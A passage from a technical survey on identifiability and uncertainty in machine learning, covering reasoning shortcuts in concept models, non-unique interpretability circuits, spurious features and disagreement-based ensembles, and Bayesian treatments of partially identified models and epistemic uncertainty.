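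The results were similar on images of simple 3D objects, where the label depends on shape, colour, material and size. All three models tested on these images scored 0.99 on labels and at most 0.25 on concepts, and the two that learned their rules scored 0.01 on rules. On the full dashcam dataset, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules.

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept bottleneck model on the parity task without the even-odd pairs. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the omitted pairs. Teaching it the correct rules directly left the score on omitted pairs at 0.01. Full concept labels raised that score to 0.40, and using both raised it to 0.97. Even then, the model's rules scored only 0.69 on the omitted pairs, with large differences between runs.

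Three less demanding remedies (reconstruction, spreading predictions over all concept values, and contrastive learning) did not improve the concepts or the rules on the full parity task, either separately or together. Contrastive learning did keep the model from merging digits, but it still allowed one-to-one confusions between them.

### Relabelling as a false alarm

Learned rules cause a problem for uncertainty estimates that given rules mostly avoid. For example, two models might learn the concept "this digit is odd" from labels that again indicate whether the sum of two digits is odd. One model outputs 1 for odd digits and the other outputs 0 for them. Both have learned the rule "odd if the two outputs differ", get every label right, and have the intended semantics.

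Suppose the two models are averaged, as in a deep ensemble. For an image of a 7, the first model gives the value 1 a probability of 1 and the second gives it a probability of 0, so the average is 0.5, as it is for every other image. The two models disagree as much as two models can, and anyone who took this disagreement for epistemic uncertainty would spend annotation money on a concept that both had learned perfectly. With ten digit values and many models, each with its own random numbering, the average would approach 0.1 for every value, which is also the output of an extractor that has learned nothing.

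The example also exposes a gap in the identifiability proof, which assumes that only one reading fits any given set of rules. Here two do. Suppose we average the two readings over whole pairs of outputs. For a 7 followed by a 4, the averaged model gives half its probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1). Both pairs give an odd sum, so the model is certain of the correct label and reaches the maximum likelihood. Extremality doesn't exclude this model, because the two blended vectors lead to the same label. The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts if one network reads both digits and parity is the only concept, yet this optimal model does not have the intended semantics. The theorem needs a further condition to exclude such symmetries.

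Whether the 0.5 is a false alarm also depends on which concepts the user wants. If the user wants the digits themselves, both models have merged five digits into one value, and uncertainty about whether an image shows a 3 or a 7 would be appropriate. The averaged output would still show the wrong kind of uncertainty, because it is uncertain between odd and even, the one distinction both models have learned.

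### What alignment would need

To remove the false alarm, one has to translate the models into a common vocabulary before averaging them. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that "equal up to reordering and renaming" is an equivalence relation, so it can hold between two learned models without reference to the true concepts. They used concept annotations to align each model, but these are missing in practice. One could instead run two models on the same unlabelled images and record which outputs occur together. In the example, the first model's 1 always occurs with the second model's 0, so swapping the second model's values removes the disagreement. The rules need the same translation, and one should then check that they agree too.

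Alignment should preserve real disagreement between models. Suppose one model distinguishes the digits 0, 1 and 2, while another merges 0 and 2 into a single value. No renaming can make the two models equivalent. A one-to-one matching would pair the merged value with either 0 or 2, which would hide half of the ambiguity. Translating the merged value as "0 or 2, equally likely" would be more accurate. For an image of a 0, the average over the two models would then be 0.75 for 0 and 0.25 for 2.

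The permitted translations also have to be narrow, so the definition allows only reordering whole concepts and renaming values within a concept. If an alignment could match complete concept vectors arbitrarily, some scrambled concepts would also count as correct. Even a permitted translation can hide a real error when the names carry meaning. A car that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" differs from a correct one only by a reordering, but the ambulance that reuses its concepts needs them named correctly. Unlabelled images can bring models into agreement with one another, but attaching the right names takes at least some annotation.

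The bears* ensemble avoids part of the problem because only its first member learns the rules along with the concepts. The remaining extractors train against those rules, which stay fixed. Fixed rules leave only one numbering of the digits for addition, but for parity they still allow odd and even to be reversed. Sharing the rules also limits the ensemble to revealing shortcuts that are compatible with what its first member learned. If that member learned to subtract parities, the other extractors have to work with subtraction.

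### Several explanations of one network

The discussion so far has concerned several models that fit the same data. One might hope to settle what a single model has learned by examining its internals, since its weights are fixed and can be inspected. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, often does this by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour in question.

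Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for matching one network. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

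Later work has examined the question in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the non-uniqueness persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that structurally different circuits computed the same function. That is close to the harmless relabelling above. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the premise of Méloux and colleagues but reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So one cannot assume that a second explanation is equivalent to the first.

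Proving that an explanation is the only one is also harder than finding it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example is enough to show that a circuit of a given size is sufficient, but showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller circuit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that large networks contain alternative circuits, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with size that some with little overlap must produce almost the same output. The small remaining difference does not change the prediction if the model prefers its answer by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found alternatives common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common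 when it was confident. The first result might suggest the opposite pattern, but it concerns circuits for a whole task and the second concerns small groups of neurons, so they need not conflict. Both concern confidence in the answer, which the parity models almost always got right without identifying the digits correctly.

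## Spurious features that fit the data as well as the intended ones

Ordinary image classifiers map an image directly to a label, without a concept layer, so their output does not show which property of the image decided the label. Their training data can leave that property undetermined too.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses cows and camels to illustrate how a spurious feature can fit the data as well as the intended one. Suppose that 1,000 training photographs show 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand. One classifier uses the animal, another uses the background, and both label every photograph correctly. If each gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, each has a log-likelihood of 1,000 × ln 0.99, or about −10. Their log-likelihoods would still be equal after a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The background is a spurious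 feature because it predicts the label in these photographs but not in general.

In the driving example, the ambiguity was about the training images themselves, since nobody could tell from the label "stop" whether an image showed a pedestrian or a red light. Here, both classifiers agree on every kind of image in the training set and differ only on new combinations, such as a cow on sand. A classifier with the right amount of uncertainty would therefore be confident about a cow on grass and unsure about a cow on sand.

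### When 50 images disagree

If 50 of the photographs are replaced with cows on sand and camels on grass, labelled by animal, the animal classifier still gets all 1,000 right, but the background classifier gets only 950 right. The background classifier's log-likelihood is highest when its confidence is 0.95, which amounts to treating the 50 exceptions as random labelling errors. Its log-likelihood is then 950 × ln 0.95 + 50 × ln 0.05, or about −199. The animal classifier's log-likelihood approaches 0 as its confidence approaches 1. The labels are thus about 10⁸⁶ times as probable under the animal rule, so the data now distinguish it from the background rule.

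Training may still favour the background. A network can learn the background first and then memorise the 50 exceptions, which gives it a perfect score on the training set. It will then misclassify about 5 per cent of new photographs with the same mix of backgrounds, so testing on them will reveal the problem. In the original case, with no exceptions, that test would not reveal it.

Only in the original case should a classifier remain uncertain about whether the label depends on the animal or the background. If it is still uncertain after the 50 exceptions are added to the training set, it has not learned from them and needs better training. Label calibration would not reveal the problem either. A background classifier with a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated on photographs with the same mix, even though it is wrong about every cow on sand.

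Sometimes a model that uses the spurious feature fits the data better than one that doesn't. For example, doctors may draw ink around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, partly because of information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate classifier on such photographs has to use the ink, and adding more of these photographs strengthens the evidence for using it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where a good rule fits the data as well as the bad ones.

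### Underspecified training

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.3 per day fits both a disease with β = 1.3 that lasts one day and one with β = 0.4 that lasts ten. At the peak, about 3 per cent of the population would be infected with the first disease, compared with about 40 per cent for the second.

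In genetics, many variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different stand-ins. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and it was only weakly correlated with their performance on British ones (rank correlation 0.135).

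The team then retrained deep networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated versions of those images, averaging 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

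Deep ensembles rely on disagreement between networks as a warning, and the evidence for this from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, is mixed. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9 per cent of its images, about twice as often as on ordinary images of the same classes. But the copies were right on only 25.9 per cent of the images and agreed on 49.1 per cent, so a typical pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent.

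D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with far more pretraining. The copies shared that pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training. They were right on 52.0 per cent of the ObjectNet images and disagreed on 25.3 per cent. By the same arithmetic, two copies gave the same wrong answer on at least about 23 per cent of the images. The disagreement was half that of the smaller network, but this minimum was no lower.

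Seeds can also determine how much a model relies on a spurious feature. The team fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team also measured whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

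### Why separately trained networks choose the same feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, constructed cases in which changing the seed makes no such difference. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature.

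In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each example consists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 also separates them perfectly, but takes four thresholds because the classes alternate in five bands. To test which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a number's values across examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the first number reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 all at once had no effect, even on the raw scores behind the network's confidence. The networks could learn from those 49, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy with them when the first number was absent.

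The image version joins a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four common image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone, but when the digit was present, swapping the vehicles hardly changed the scores.

In an experiment that closely resembles the case with 50 exceptions, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while every complex feature still predicted it perfectly. Six networks of different sizes reached 98.4 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training data but only about 95 per cent on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. They had apparently learned the noisy feature and memorised most of the exceptions, even though the complex features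 fit the data better.

A deep ensemble does little about this. Separately trained networks start from different weights and see the examples in a different order, but they share the data, the objective and usually the architecture, which determine which feature is easiest to learn. If the background is easiest, every member confidently classifies a cow on sand as a camel. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks ignored every complex feature in their datasets.

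Unlike the BERT models, these networks did not differ in their use of a shortcut. A plausible explanation is that the seed can affect which feature a network uses when the features are similarly difficult, but cannot make it ignore a much easier one. It is less clear how often real data contain a much easier feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because it is hard to define a "feature" in natural ones. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the networks people use in practice.

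### Forcing networks to disagree

If separate training does not produce different classifiers, one can add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Two methods from 2022 apply this term to a second, unlabeled set of images, because every acceptable classifier has to give the same labels on the training images.

Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, trains one network with several output heads, usually two. Each head $f_i$ has to fit the training labels, and the full objective is

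$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how strongly the two depend on each other. The third penalises a head whose overall proportions of predicted labels on the unlabelled images are far from the expected proportions. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

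Suppose the unlabelled set contains cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers, and the first head uses the background. The two penalties then depend on how the second head treats these images:

| Second head on the unlabelled images | Agreement with first head | Mutual information | Proportion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
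| Gives the opposite of the background answer | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Uses the animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour a head that reverses every answer the first head gives, but that head would still use the background. The mutual information penalty is as high for this head as for a copy of the first, because each head's answers can be worked out from the other's. The proportion penalty rules out a head that calls everything a cow, so only the head that uses the animal avoids both penalties.

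In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, asks for labels on the top few, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, but a single label was sometimes enough. In the cow example, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand would in principle be enough to choose between the heads.

Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. After every training image with a mismatched bird and background was removed, DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while an ordinary ensemble reached 34.8 per cent on its own worst combination. Giving the ordinary ensemble the same selection stage raised its accuracy only to 36.0 per cent, because neither of its members had learned to use the bird. On the images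 that join digits to vehicles, DivDis exceeded 75 per cent, while the standard methods did no better than guessing.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole networks one after another. The first network, $h_1$, trains normally. The second, $h_2$, has to fit the same labels, but for each unlabelled image $\tilde{x}$ it also pays the penalty

$$-\log\Bigl(p_1^{(0)}\,p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}\,p_2^{(0)}\Bigr)$$

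where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first network gives "camel" a probability of 0.99 for a cow on sand, the second pays 3.9 for doing the same, 0.69 for an even split, and only 0.02 for giving "cow" 0.99. The method's name is D-BAT, for "diversity by disagreement training".

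They proved that this works in an idealised version of the cow example. Two binary features always agree in training, the first network uses one of them, and the unlabelled data consist of the combinations in which they differ. Minimising the objective then makes the second network use the other feature. Averaging the two networks' predictions gives exactly the uncertainty that the training data warrant, with full confidence when the features agree and a probability of 0.5 when they differ.

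When colour perfectly predicted a digit's label in training, a normally trained network scored 12.3 per cent on randomly coloured digits, and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2 per cent. Choosing the better network required labelled validation images in which colour and shape varied independently. On natural data, the gains varied. Accuracy on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images for cancer detection, rose from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent at a new hospital. On Office-Home, which covers 65 kinds of household and office object, it went from 50.4 to 51.1 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

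Pagliardini and colleagues also measured confidence by training ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photographs and testing them on images from a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the original classes was similar, at 92 per cent for the ordinary ensembles and 91.2 per cent for D-BAT. The comparison somewhat favours D-BAT, because its networks had also been trained to disagree on unlabelled photographs of five other classes.

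### When the unlabelled images don't separate the features

Both methods need unlabelled images for which the competing features predict different labels. If the unlabelled set, like the training set, contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background give the same answer to every image. Their mutual information is 0.69, the same as for two copies of the background head, so the objective does not favour the pair that uses different features.

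However, the penalty for agreement remains, and a flexible network may reduce it in an unhelpful way. If the unlabelled photographs come from another camera, the second D-BAT network can learn to recognise the camera, answer correctly on training images and give the opposite answer to the first network's on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce an additional shortcut when the training and unlabelled sets are easier to tell apart than the features are to learn. The ensemble would then be uncertain about every photograph from the new camera, including cows on grass, and its uncertainty would be unrelated to the choice between animal and background.

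Strong pressure to disagree can also cause the second network to make errors when the first is right. For Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only one millionth, and they warn that a larger weight could cause these errors when the unlabelled images resemble the training images.

The unlabelled images need not match the test images, but a mismatch can lower accuracy substantially. In the version that joins digits to vehicles, D-BAT scored 73.3 per cent when the unlabelled set had the same kinds of picture as the test set. It scored 58.0 per cent when frogs, cats and other categories replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled set, and guessing gives 50. A similar change barely affected its score on the coloured digits.

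Reasoning shortcuts leave the labels unchanged, so even a perfect unlabelled set would not be enough if the networks could differ only in the labels they predict. The networks have to differ in the concepts themselves, and some ensembles for neuro-symbolic predictors are built to do this.

### Calibration across environments

Training data often come from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or cameras, and a spurious feature may be more reliable in some than in others. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use this variation to exclude such features. They call the sources environments, and require a classifier $f$ to be calibrated in each training environment $e$ separately:

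$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e\,] = \alpha \quad \text{for every output } \alpha \text{ and every } e$$

Suppose that animal and background match in 95 per cent of the photographs from one region and 80 per cent of those from another, with equally many from each. A classifier that relies on the background and always reports a confidence of 0.875 is perfectly calibrated on the pooled photographs, but underconfident in the first region and overconfident in the second. No other fixed confidence would be calibrated in both regions. A classifier that relies on the animal is always right, so it can be calibrated in both by being fully confident.

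A bad classifier can pass the test. If half the animals in each region are cows, a classifier that gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 for every photograph passes. A good classifier must therefore also be accurate.

The test also requires the rate at which background and animal match to differ between environments. If the match is 95 per cent in both regions, a background classifier with a confidence of 0.95 is calibrated in both, even though the exceptions make the animal rule identifiable. The background classifier also passes, with full confidence, if the match is perfect in both. Calibration across environments therefore can't distinguish the two rules in the original 1,000 photographs, where the match is perfect, however many regions they come from. It helps when exceptions occur at different rates in different regions and ordinary training has made poor use of them.

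Wald and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear classifiers. It assumes that the features are normally distributed given the label, and that the label is equally common in every environment. Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the other $d_{\text{sp}}$ features, the spurious ones, relate to it differently in different environments. If there are more than $2d_{\text{sp}}$ training environments, and they differ in enough independent ways, then any linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives the spurious features zero weight and is also calibrated in every new environment of this type. With ten spurious features, the guarantee requires at least 21 training environments.

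Wald and colleagues call the required variety between environments mild because environments with randomly chosen parameters have it with probability 1. But real hospitals and regions are not random draws and may well share a bias. The proof also assumes exact calibration and unlimited data. A second theorem, with similar conditions, covers linear regression in which some features cause the outcome. Wald and colleagues regard the theorems as motivation for their method, not a full justification of it.

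The method, CLOvE, adds a penalty for miscalibration in each environment to the usual loss. For an environment with $m$ examples, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - f_i)(c_j - f_j)\,k(f_i, f_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $k$ is larger the closer the two confidences are. If a model is overconfident on many predictions with similar confidence, the products are positive and the penalty grows. It works as a smooth version of the ECE, without the bins. Every training example needs a record of its environment, but the method uses no data from the new one.

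On satellite images, fine-tuning a normally trained network with CLOvE raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6 to 44.2 per cent. At an unseen hospital in Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 75.8 per cent, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 14.4 to 4.9 points. Calibration also helped in choosing between models. Across 300 models trained on digits whose colour was a misleading clue, those with lower average expected calibration error (ECE) over the training environments tended to be more accurate after the link between colour and label was reversed (correlation −0.92).

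A medical example from D'Amour and colleagues suggests some caution about relying on a few environments. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights of the last training stage. Two versions had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different curves on a fifth type. A clinic using the fifth type could not have determined from the results on the other four which version's confidence to trust.

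## What an exact Bayesian learner would still be unsure of

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on one feature even when others fitted the data better, so their confidence depended on the training procedure as well as the evidence. An exact Bayesian learner's confidence doesn't depend on a training procedure in this way, because the learner never picks a single hypothesis. It starts with a probability for every hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies each one by the probability of the training data under that hypothesis. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior probabilities. The learner then averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, but it shows how much uncertainty the data and the prior together justify.

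### Prior odds that survive the data

For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree on the probability of every possible training observation, then the likelihood ratio $P(D \mid h_1)/P(D \mid h_2)$ is 1 for samples of any size, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

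Suppose the learner's prior favours the animal rule over the background rule by 3 to 1, and each rule gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The rules agree on all 1,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, so the labels leave the odds at 3 to 1. For another cow on grass, the learner gives "cow" a probability of 0.99. For a cow on sand, it gives 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.75. The learner is rightly less sure about the cow on sand, because the rules disagree about it.

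If none of the training photographs show a mismatched background, the prior alone determines how unsure the learner is. With prior odds of 99 to 1 for the animal rule, the learner gives "cow" a probability of 0.98, which gives little warning. With the same odds for the background rule, the learner gives "cow" a probability of 0.02 and is confidently wrong. If 50 of the photographs do show mismatched backgrounds, the prior soon stops mattering, because each one multiplies the odds for the animal rule by 99, and all 50 together multiply them by about 10¹⁰⁰.

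For concepts, the prior can even determine which images look ambiguous. Suppose a learner for the driving task considers only two readings, the correct one and one that interprets every "stop" scene as "red light only", and gives them equal weight. It is unsure about the pedestrian when an image shows only a pedestrian, but certain about both concepts when an image shows only a red light. A learner that has the same training labels but gives equal weight to all 27 label-preserving remappings is unsure about both concepts in both images.

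### Partially identified models

Statisticians call a model partially identified when unlimited data would narrow a quantity to a set of values but not to a single one. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that Bayesian analysis of a model the data cannot fully determine is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. In such a model, however, the data leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged.

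In digit addition, examples can rule out most readings without changing an exact Bayesian learner's uncertainty about a particular digit. Suppose the learner is given the sums but must infer the values of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are 10,000 readings, or ways to assign values to all four, and suppose the prior weights them equally. The examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 rule out all but 60. The learner still gives each value of the digit 4 a probability of 1/10, as before, because each pairs with exactly one value of the digit 5 to make 9.

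It has learned something about 3, which can now only have a value from 0 to 5. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that, in general, given the part of the model that the data identify, beliefs about the rest stay exactly as they were in the prior, but a learner can still learn about the rest indirectly if the identified part limits which values are possible. Here the data identify the total of 3 and 2, and a total of 5 leaves fewer possible values for each digit than a total of 9. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a suitable prior can make an otherwise unidentified quantity identified in the Bayesian sense. The prior then supplies the missing link between that quantity and the data, so the conclusion depends on how accurate that link is.

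The prior affects the intervals that a Bayesian analysis reports. Suppose that 80 per cent of 1,000 driving images have the label "stop", and we want to know what share of all images contain a pedestrian. The labels permit any share from 0 to about 0.8. A classical confidence interval extends slightly further, to about 0.82, to allow for sampling error in the 80 per cent. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range can report a 95 per cent interval from 0 to about 0.76, because that interval already contains 95 per cent of the probability. This excludes a share of 0.78, even though the labels provide no evidence against it. More images would bring the classical limit down towards 0.80 but leave the Bayesian one near 0.76. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples the Bayesian sets leave out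 part of the estimated range, while the classical ones extend beyond it.

*Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* describes how the posterior behaves for quantities that the data restrict only through inequalities. As the sample grows, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the region the inequalities permit but stays above a positive constant inside it. The data thus determine the region's boundary, and the prior still shapes the posterior inside the region.

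One response is to report the region itself. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), a Bayesian analysis of the region needs no prior on the quantity the data leave open. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a flexible prior on the identifiable part alone (in the driving case, the share of "stop" labels) and converts its posterior into one for the region. A high posterior probability that the region is empty indicates that the model's assumptions are wrong. A concept extractor could likewise output the confusion set, "pedestrian, red light or both", instead of a single probability for "pedestrian". Users would learn which readings remain possible without trusting anyone's prior, but they would lose any sound prior knowledge about which reading is more likely.

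### A hidden bit that the training data never touch

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) reduces the cow on sand to a much simpler example. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1, and a single fair coin flip sets a hidden bit $J$. Every training input comes from region 0, where each label is a separate coin flip unrelated to $J$. The learner has to predict a label in region 1, where every label equals $J$.

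The standard way to measure its uncertainty splits the total into two terms. With $Y_\star$ for the label to be predicted and $D_n$ for $n$ training examples,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about an outcome, and is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew $J$. The epistemic term is the mutual information between $J$ and the label, or how much knowing $J$ would reduce uncertainty about the label.

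In this example, $J$ determines the label, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is log 2. The training labels have the same distribution whether $J$ is 0 or 1, so the epistemic term stays at log 2 however many of them the learner sees. But a single label from region 1 would reduce it to 0.

This conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal described in 2017 as the part that enough data can explain away. Many later papers use "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. If "enough data" means more data from the training distribution, the uncertainty about $J$ is not epistemic by that definition, although the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. It cannot be aleatoric either, because the aleatoric term is 0. Young proves from this that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

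Young acknowledges that earlier critics had already distinguished where uncertainty comes from and whether data can reduce it. A defender could reply that "reducible" only meant reducible by some data or other. Young accepts that this rescues the definition, but only by making reducibility depend on what data one can collect. Systems that send every input with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling from the same source rely on a narrower meaning, reducible by more data from that source, even if their designers would define the term more broadly.

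### More data or different data

Young replaces the two-way division with three kinds of uncertainty:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the hidden variable is known
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the training distribution would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from another source, or of another type, would remove

The digit task has both kinds of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the training distribution contains the pairs 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 4 + 3, but the learner has seen only the first two. With equal prior weights, its uncertainty about the digit 4 is log 10, or 2.30. After it sees 4 + 3 = 7, six values remain possible and the uncertainty falls to log 6, or 1.79. The 0.51 that this example removed was sample-reducible. The remaining 1.79 is mechanism-reducible, because every further example will repeat one of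 the three sums. To reduce it, somebody has to label a digit or add a pair such as 4 + 4 to the training distribution.

How quickly data from a new region help depends on how noisy they are. In a version of the two-region example where each label in region 1 is wrong with probability 0.1, the epistemic term starts at 0.37 and stays there however much data comes from region 0. Young proves that it shrinks exponentially with the number of labels from region 1, and the bound is about 0.006 after ten labels.

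A small overlap between the regions makes the concept identifiable in principle, but often this is of little use with an ordinary amount of training data. If one training example in a million comes from region 1, the epistemic term eventually falls to zero, but by Young's bound at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 examples. Identifying the concept is strictly impossible only when the overlap is exactly zero, as it is for the 1,000 matching photographs and for label-preserving remappings.

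A single number for epistemic uncertainty does not show whether to collect more of the same kind of data or a different kind. In the driving task, a system that requested the correct action for its most uncertain images would get the answer "stop" each time and learn nothing about pedestrians. It would need labels for the concepts in those same images instead.

### What one more observation is worth

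Young also derives an exact formula for how much an additional observation $Z$ reduces the epistemic term:

$$\Delta \text{EU}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid D_n) - \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid Y_\star, D_n)$$

The quantity $I(J; Z \mid D_n)$ is what the observation reveals about the hidden variable. The formula subtracts what the observation would still reveal about it if the answer $Y_\star$ were already known, since that part has no bearing on the answer. The result can be positive, zero or negative:

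| Situation | Observation | Information about $J$ | Still informative if the answer were known | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | Label from region 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two regions | Label from region 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| What is the digit 4? | Another 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the digit 4? | Concept label for a 3 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| What is the digit 4? | Concept label for a 7 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
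| Two separate coins | Whether they match | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The digit rows assume that the learner has seen all three sums and that the hidden variable is the correct reading of all ten digits. A label for 7 is the most informative observation in the table, but it is useless for this purpose because 7 appears in none of the sums. A label for 3 resolves the question because the sums tie 3 to 4. The usual active learning rule selects the observation with the most information about the model, so it would choose the 7, while Young's formula would choose the 3.

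In the last row, $J$ is one coin and the answer is another. At first, knowing $J$ would not help the learner predict the answer. After the learner is told that the coins match, knowing $J$ would determine the answer, so the epistemic term rises from 0 to log 2. The learner still predicts the answer as well as before, because the answer is still a fair coin flip to it, so the uncertainty has moved from the aleatoric term to the epistemic one. In general, new data cannot raise the total uncertainty on average, so any average rise in the epistemic term comes with at least as large an average fall in the aleatoric term.

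When training observations have the same distribution for every $J$, the first term of the formula is zero. The value of more such data is then zero or negative, so the epistemic term stays the same or rises. It stays the same in the two-region example and the digit task.

The epistemic term rises in Young's other construction, which uses smooth random curves. Two hypotheses give the curve the same distribution between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, but give it different amounts of fluctuation outside that range. At 4, just beyond the data, additional training points make each hypothesis's prediction more precise, which makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. Knowing which hypothesis is true would therefore help more. The epistemic term there rose from 0.0115 with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32, increasing at every step. At 8, much further from the data, it stayed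 at 0.1155 to the precision of the measurement.

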